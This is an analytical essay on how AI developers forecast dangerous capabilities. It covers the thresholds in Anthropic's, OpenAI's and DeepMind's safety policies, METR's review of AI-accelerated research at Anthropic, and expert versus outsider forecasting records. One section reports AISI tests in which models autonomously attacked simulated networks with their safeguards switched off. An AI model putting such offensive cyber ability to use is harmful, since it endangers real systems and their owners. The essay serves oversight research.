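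In May 2025, as a precaution, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological misuse. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that need as it had for earlier models.

A simple rule shows how weak the evidence for such a declaration can be. Let p be the chance that the model has the ability, C the cost of the safeguards and L the harm they would prevent if it does. The safeguards are worth having when

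p × L > C, or p > C / L

If missing a crossing would do twenty times as much harm as declaring one, a company should declare that its model has crossed the danger threshold whenever it puts the probability above 5%. A declaration therefore doesn't show that the company thinks its model has probably crossed the threshold. A forecast that the next model will be "treated as" dangerous can also come true even if the model isn't dangerous.

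### How the safety policies use forecasts

OpenAI (2023) promised to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks when it introduced its safety policy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, so a test at the end of training would come too late.

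The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with training efficiency. The buffer was meant to ensure that a model would fail the company's tests some way before it became dangerous. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change its abilities.

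Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Under it, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it admits that it can't specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is probably realistic, since tests go out of date quickly, but it leaves outsiders with few predictions to score.

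Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its version of September 2025, uses early-warning tests. Each has an alert level, which the company sets so that a model will trigger it before any model can reach the dangerous level between one round of tests and the next. Choosing the alert level requires a forecast of how much models will improve between rounds. If ability doubles every D months and the company tests every t months, the alert level should be no higher than

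2^(−t/D)

of the dangerous level. With six months between tests and a doubling time of eight months, that is 59%.

### OpenAI's biology warning

OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach its High level in biology. A model at that level could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's o3 was still below it. The post gave no date or probability. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the High level.

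OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 29 days later and treated it as High. Three weeks after that, it did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5, the direct successor to o3. Both decisions were precautionary. OpenAI wrote in the documents accompanying each model that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's June warning correctly predicted what the company would declare, and the declarations came quickly. But OpenAI made the declarations itself, and it already ran biology tests on its models during training, so by June it may have seen early results from the models it was warning about. It is harder to judge whether those models had the ability it predicted. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help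 from AI models of that period made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial of this size could miss a modest effect, but the result suggests that the models of summer 2025 may not have met OpenAI's definition.

The warning was still useful. OpenAI had already put early versions of its safeguards on models below the threshold, including o3, and used that experience to fix problems before it needed the safeguards.

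### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

If AI speeds up AI research enough, every other dangerous ability may arrive sooner than planned. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

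Doubling the rate of progress would require researchers' work to speed up by much more than a factor of two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their own work has to speed up by more than the threefold increase in efficiency progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in efficiency gains. For efficiency gains that come two to three times as fast, she calculates a labour speed-up of four to nine times, which she raises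 to about ten because the easiest ideas run out faster.

Anthropic's staff informally report an about 12-fold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

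Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called an overall speedup above two "plausible". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

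METR was right about this. The public sentence gave the central estimate accurately, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the threshold was some way off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

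METR's own estimate appeared the same day, 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimated rate of improvement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if the data include other companies' models.

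Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers. The evaluators added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her reading is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't settle it, because METR measured well-specified tasks while the threshold concerns overall ability, and the low end of METR's range is far below two.

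Early in November, Anthropic told investors in a share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it filed an amendment saying that it had. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, "rather than" on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the amendment, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

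Both statements can be true because the policy covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. The November declaration is therefore a forecast, and an unusually consequential one for a company to publish about itself. But it is hard to score because Anthropic did not state how fast it expects progress to be, over what period, or with what probability. If its models improve at 1.6 times the old rate in 2027, the company could say either that the forecast was wrong or that it had expected the doubling later.

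Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Read literally, this means a forecast about future models does not yet trigger the requirement.

OpenAI set a more distant line, its Critical level for self-improvement, which requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the time the company could confirm months of fivefold progress, much of the danger might have arrived, so it would need a forecast to act in time. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the line is too permissive and that OpenAI leaves "several months" and a "generational" improvement undefined. It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body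 finds that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. That criterion would be clearer, but nobody can use it yet, because two months of work is more than 300 hours and METR's tasks can reliably measure only up to 16.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt. The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company put this down to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International calls the lab's chief, said in an interview that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

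The lab may have changed its mind, or the facts may have changed with the newer models. Both accounts could also be correct, because if other sources of progress are shrinking, AI can contribute a great deal while the overall rate of progress stays the same. Anthropic considered this case in a July 2026 revision and decided that it would not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue. In the same revision, Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Two companies could therefore get the same amount of help from AI and report opposite results, depending on what they compare it with.

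### How quickly the test networks fell

Outside measurements of cyber ability are better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and records how far a model gets when it attacks them without human help.

| Test network | Earlier result | First model to finish it |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a small company network, 32 steps | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts |
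| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | No model had finished it | A later version of Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy: a hardened company network, AISI's most difficult | GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in every completed run, as AISI reported on 1 December 2026 |

AISI reports the figures for the first network, and Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports those for the second. Reliable success on the hardest network came about eight months after the first success on the easiest. The last test had no active defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one.

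AISI's own projections of progress were too slow. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. A company that assumed eight-month doubling and ran tests every six months might have set its alert level at 59% of a dangerous ability. With doubling every 4.7 months, its models would have gone from the alert level to the dangerous level in about three and a half months instead of six.

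Developers gave some warning. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level of cybersecurity capability. The following February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, again as a precaution. The December statement described a planning assumption, and OpenAI may have thought that any particular model was unlikely to reach that level.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. That level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had already tested the model, so this was an uncertain detection more than a forecast. AISI believes its December result supports the Critical rating OpenAI gave both Astra models. No developer appears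 to have published a date or probability for any of these networks being compromised.

Forecasting from general progress would have been sensible. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber abilities increasingly appear as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, so a company may cross the threshold without training its model to hack.

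### Whether tests would catch a step change in biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns existing weapons, and Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it. The higher one concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model, from a weapon's design through its use, in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose help the team would otherwise need.

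In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance.

The cyber results give some support to this doubt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Results on a long task can jump like this because one missing skill blocks the whole task. Failure on a biology test may likewise be weak evidence of how close the model is to success.

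Finer measurements help here, as they do with ordinary test scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two OpenAI models on challenges of graded difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top grade. Graded results like these are far easier to extrapolate than "never" and "always". Similarly, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the first network, which showed that models were halfway through before any finished. Biologists can score separate steps too, but laboratory trials are slow, and nobody can safely test the complete task of making a new weapon. Mowshowitz's doubt is therefore stronger for biology than it would be for hacking.

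### What published probabilities would allow

None of the company statements described here included a probability, although the companies do make numerical forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it see, which includes forecasts of a future model's scores.

If a company stated a probability, readers could distinguish what it believes from how cautious it is. In August 2026, Anthropic could have put the chance that AI had already doubled its rate of progress at, say, 40%. That would have been much clearer to readers than "not yet", and Anthropic could still have argued that 40% did not justify declaring that the threshold had been crossed.

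Published probabilities would also let outsiders check a company's calibration, as with forecasts of ordinary abilities. A company that released five major models a year and forecast three thresholds for each would make 15 forecasts a year, enough for a rough check after two or three years. The forecasts would have to be about outcomes the company does not control, such as whether the next model will finish Zero Energy in at least half of AISI's runs. Whether the company will treat the next model as High is a poor question, because the company decides the answer.

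Companies may object that publishing such numbers would reveal to competitors how strong their next model is. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. Companies could instead give the forecasts to an evaluator such as METR before training starts, and let it publish them once the model is released.

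## Whether builders forecast better than outsiders

Professors, professional forecasters and critics also make forecasts about a company's next model. They have seen less of the model than the company has, but they also gain less from a particular answer. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reported that they could not tell experts' dates from non-experts'. This seemed to show that working in the field made little difference.

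Armstrong and Sotala misread a spreadsheet when they separated experts' predictions from non-experts'. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their data had no column for who was an expert. It had eight columns for how each person had reached the prediction, one of which was labelled "expert authority". That label covered experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts, so an AI researcher who argued from a model counted as a non-expert. The label applied to 62 entries and not to the other 33, exactly the group sizes that Armstrong and Sotala had given for experts and non-experts. Both men agreed that this was the mistake.

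Some people, including I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, were classed as both experts and non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, was classed as an expert, while Ben Goertzel, who was building OpenCog, was classed as a non-expert. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by the kind of person who made them.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
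|---|---|---|
| People working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People trying to build general intelligence expected it soonest, and their dates resembled futurists' dates more than those of other AI researchers. The table shows who was more optimistic, but it can't show who was more accurate because most of the predicted dates had not yet come.

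The sample was also tiny. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, and those sizes also reproduce the overall figures Armstrong gave. If those sizes are right, one different prediction in the last group would move its percentage by more than 12 points. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Neither the original finding nor the correction is therefore strong evidence about whether to believe a builder.

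### Knowing more and gaining more

The argument for trusting builders needs four premises:

1. Builders have information that outsiders lack, such as results from unreleased models and next year's computing budget.
2. That information bears on the thing they are forecasting.
3. They reason well from it.
4. They say in public what they believe.

Nobody seriously disputes that builders have private information, but how much it helps depends on the question. Early test results help a lot in forecasting the next model's capabilities and very little in forecasting unemployment. People can also know a project intimately and still misjudge how long it will take, as Kahneman's textbook team and Lenat both did. Critics usually dispute the last premise, about honesty.

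The argument that self-interest biases developers' forecasts assumes that a forecast benefits the developer whether or not it is true, and that this benefit changes what the developer says. To correct for the bias, listeners must also know its direction and size. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* compared the heads of AI companies with those of tobacco and cryptocurrency companies, and wrote, "It's their job to overhype." That is a fair account of the motive, but it doesn't establish how much to discount their forecasts.

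It is unclear in which direction a company's incentives bias its forecasts. Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps a company raise money and recruit engineers. Warning of danger may bring regulation, but it may also benefit a company that wants stricter export controls or rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

The public record may leave out some of the best-informed forecasts by builders, because some builders don't publish theirs. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. OpenAI hired him a year later. While he worked there, he was limited in what he could say publicly, and the sequel he had promised did not appear.

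A chief executive's statement that AGI will arrive within five years is weaker evidence of what they believe if they have a motive to say it regardless. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive privately expects AGI within five years, and an executive who expects it would say so 90% of the time. If one who doesn't expect it would say so only 10% of the time, hearing the statement should raise the listener's estimate of that private belief from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. If one who doesn't expect it would say so 60% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 60%. If both would say so 90% of the time, the estimate should stay at 50%, because the statement gives no evidence of what the executive believes.

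None of these cases makes the statement evidence that AGI is far away. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander warns against a similar mistake, in which people hear that forecasts are unreliable and conclude that the truth must lie in the direction they already favoured.

### Dreyfus and the methods of 1965

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who built no AI systems, saw some things more clearly than the builders did. His 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, examined game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In each, he found early success on simple cases, followed by very little progress. Researchers saw the early successes as first steps toward intelligence, but Dreyfus thought they would not lead there.

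Programs of the time worked through explicit rules and long lists of possibilities, and Dreyfus doubted that more rules would give them certain human abilities. A good chess player senses which part of the board matters without checking every piece. A reader uses context to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, and people can generally tell what is essential in a situation from what is incidental. Twenty years later, expert systems were brittle in much the way he had described. In their study of famous predictions, Armstrong and colleagues also found him largely right about the methods of his day.

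He did less well beyond those methods. In 1965 he remarked that no existing program could play even amateur chess. A program from MIT beat him in 1967, which was awkward for him but didn't refute a remark about earlier programs. He also thought major progress would need a different kind of computer, more like the brain. Today's neural networks borrow loosely from the brain, but they run on digital computers.

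Dreyfus had no AI project to protect, but AI's failure would support his philosophical theory. He had also read the builders' papers closely. His case shows what an informed critic can add, but it doesn't support dismissing a field without studying it.

### Outsiders who expected too little

Since about 2020, outsiders have more often erred by predicting too little progress. Professional forecasters whose predictions for the MATH test were far too low also expected scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, the best model scored 68%. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the forecasting contest, had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress still. His later forecasts of both scores, for July 2023, were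 more accurate, with the results falling near the middle of his ranges.

A 2022 tournament came closer to a fair comparison because it put the same questions to 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

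| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters were both too pessimistic, but on average the experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability. Their knowledge of the field could explain this, but the climate questions suggest that specialists may simply expect more of their own technology, which happened to be right in AI. On those questions, experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and they were further from the truth. They forecast that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters forecast 0.32 million,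 and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both were less accurate than a simple extrapolation of past trends.

Large surveys of AI researchers are just as hard to interpret. In 2016 Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school history essay. Alexander graded their answers in 2023 and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late. That was an impressive result, but when Grace repeated the survey in 2022, nine milestones arrived earlier than forecast and none late, by Alexander's count. ChatGPT reached five of those nine three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

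The 2022 respondents gave future dates for things that had already happened, such as a program beating champions at poker. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable for a hard problem. Forecasts made this way look accurate when the technology happens to arrive on time. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved back by three years.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026, which gives an overrun ratio of about 0.06. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a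 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd, who had thought AI progress might be very fast, gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Builders don't come out of this much better, given OpenAI's official forecast of "very small" discoveries for 2026.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited anyone to forecast the state of AI a year later. Most of the 421 participants came through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior people with some AI experience, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

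| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contest problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
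| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, considering how rapidly AI changed that year, but the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced a score of about 24% for its o3 model while the survey was open. People who answered before the announcement gave forecasts well below the eventual result, and those who answered afterwards were somewhat above it.

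When forecasting scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, some respondents reasoned that companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would attract scrutiny. This made their forecasts worse because they misjudged the size of this bias.

Inside knowledge of current revenue might have helped only a little on the revenue question. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The companies' finance departments knew their own parts of that total. But tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. The forecasters' main mistake was to underestimate growth, and the survey can't show whether the companies expected that growth.

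Forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons moving from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score is about 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question, where many respondents doubted that models could give a novice meaningful help. But OpenAI's first declarations at that level were precautionary, so the 30% may have been a more reasonable forecast of the models' ability than of the company's decision.

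Cotra, who finished third, graded her own forecasts and published the results. She had been slightly too optimistic about benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the opposite of the error people usually expect. For 2026, she listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by December. One was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal, which AI did months before December.

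### Metaculus and the missing comparison

Metaculus, a forecasting website that weights people's answers by their past accuracy, ran a prize tournament on AI progress. Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The forecasts had no overall bias up or down, but they were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and the number of research papers. They beat chance only narrowly and scored much worse than the site's usual forecasts. Prieto doubts that some of the computing questions had much to do with AI, since they concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

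This evidence doesn't settle whether builders forecast better than outsiders, because it includes no separate set of answers to the same questions from the builders of the leading systems. There seems to be no OpenAI forecast of its 2025 Cybench score to compare with the 62%, and no probability that a developer gave in 2022 for the Olympiad gold medal. Some respondents to the surveys of AI researchers work at leading companies, but the headline results combine their answers with those of academics who may never have trained a large model.

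Comparing forecasts that answer slightly different questions is often misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert in the panel run by Murphy and colleagues expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Shane Legg gives even odds for 2028, 22 years earlier. But the panel's AGI must beat nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation at a limited cost, whereas Legg's "minimal" version only has to match what most people can do. The gap therefore reflects different definitions as well as real disagreement.

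Todd compared the groups using whatever forecasts each had made about the previous 18 months. In his judgement, superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, AI experts were less so, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months. That implies an overrun ratio between 1 and 3, and Dario Amodei's forecast about code falls within that range. Todd's rule comes from a period of unusually fast progress, and it would have worked badly for Elon Musk's forecasts about his cars.

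### Who publishes a date

Public forecasts come from people who chose to make them, so they may not represent researchers as a whole. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers expect AGI within five years and the other 80 expect it later. If half of the first group and one in 20 of the second publish their forecasts, ten of the 14 published forecasts, or about 71%, will be for AGI within five years, although only a fifth of the researchers hold that view.

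Two sets of forecasts for 2025 are consistent with this. The dated claims in *2025 in AI predictions* were mostly too optimistic, including one that a model would score 75% on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam, where the best result the collection records was 37.2%. The AI Digest medians for the same year were roughly right on benchmarks. People wrote the claims in the collection because they had something striking to say, whereas AI Digest asked everyone the same questions. (People who expected little from AI were probably also less likely to fill in its survey.)

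Builders are also self-selected. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away has less reason to join a company trying to build it, so the staff's short timelines may partly reflect who chose to join, not only what they have seen at work. To that extent, an outsider who treats those timelines as inside information is counting opinions the staff already held as new evidence.

### Matthews's case for the insiders

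*The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026) is a former journalist's account of wrongly dismissing concerns about AI. At a conference in 2015, Matthews met several people who thought AI might soon transform the world, and he wrote an article calling the concern a distraction from poverty and animal welfare. One of them, Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic, and another, Amanda Askell, shaped the personality of its Claude models. Matthews had assumed that if the risk were real, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be reacting to it. He now thinks they were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it.

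Matthews also cites a more recent forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. In 2024, Aschenbrenner projected that spending on AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Matthews puts the likely total at $650 to $700 billion. An investor who had halved the projection because it came from an enthusiast would have greatly underestimated spending.

The group Matthews defends is a community worried about AI risk, and only some of its members build AI. The relevant systems did not exist in 2015, so its early members relied on general arguments about where the technology could lead. Their success is therefore little evidence of the value of inside information. Matthews also picked his examples knowing how things had turned out, and he works for a grant-maker that has long funded this community. He does mention a failure, the Extropians, an earlier group of technological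 optimists whose speculation went badly wrong. His case is good evidence that outsiders should not dismiss a forecast because it sounds strange. It is weaker evidence for any particular date, because predicting a date is much harder than predicting in 2015 that AI would matter enormously.

### When outsiders saw inside

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. He and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. They have since published regular revisions. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their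 forecasts only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

After METR published its findings from inside Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used them in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They all now think a company will probably have AI in 2027 that it would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI, provided nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%.

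These forecasters are careful and publish their models, and they changed their forecasts by a year or more after one look at a company's internal data. This is the clearest sign so far that builders know things that matter to a forecast. But it also means that a large change in outside opinion rests mostly on a single, heavily redacted assessment.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought people should have changed their views earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. "Did you need three people from METR", he asked, to believe the companies? People who can't tell an honest company from a boastful one could reasonably say yes. METR had seen the data and had no model to sell, so its report was much stronger evidence than the companies' own statements. Even so, the report didn't produce agreement. Mowshowitz read it and put the chance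 of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

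## Correcting a forecast with a reference class

Planners can adjust a developer's forecast date by the amount that similar forecasts have missed in the past. This works best when there are many similar projects whose forecasts tend to err in the same way. AI developers have often been too optimistic about dates, but they have made few forecasts that can be checked, and people disagree about which past projects resemble today's.

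### Why plans run late

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described the planning fallacy as a failure to use evidence that forecasters already have. A publisher who wants to predict the sales of a new novel knows something about its plot and author, and also knows how novels usually sell. People rely mostly on the first kind of information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. (DARPA paid for this research, six years before it published its own milestones for speech recognition and self-driving vehicles.)

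A detailed plan makes it easy to overlook how many things have to go right. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. If ten such problems each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A planner who considers the problems one at a time can reasonably call each unlikely and still have a 40% chance of delay. Adding some slack rarely fixes this, because people start from the original estimate and don't move far enough from it. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate how long a project will take even when they are penalized for it, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation.

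In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured the error among 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses. They asked each student for a best estimate of the completion date, and for the dates if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in.

| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Students who finished by then |
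|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Dividing the actual average by the best estimate gives an overrun ratio of 1.6. Just over half the students finished later than even their worst-case date. Students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77), so it makes more sense to lengthen such a forecast than to discard it.

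The averages leave out four of the 37 students because they had not finished two semesters later, when the researchers stopped keeping records. If two semesters are about 240 days, including those four raises the average from 55.5 days to at least 75.

In a later experiment, the researchers told some participants to connect their past experience with their new prediction, and the optimistic bias disappeared. Without that instruction, people tended to blame earlier delays on outside causes that seemed unlikely to recur. Simon similarly explained his chess forecast by saying that the increase in work he had expected never came. Observers who predicted other people's completion times made the opposite error and expected them to take longer than they did. Critics of AI companies are observers too, so they can't assume that a later date is more accurate.

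### Flyvbjerg's three steps

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction and computing projects, turned this research into a procedure that governments could use. The British government adopted it for large transport projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects. It has to be broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members are truly comparable with the new project.
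2. Collect reliable data on how those projects turned out, and work out how often errors of each size occurred.
3. Place the new project in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

For example, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) advises adding 40% to an ordinary cost estimate for a railway if investors can accept a 50% risk of going over budget. Investors who want a smaller risk have to add more. A safety team can use the same method, but because it usually worries more about a capability arriving early, it has to look at the projects that finished soonest.

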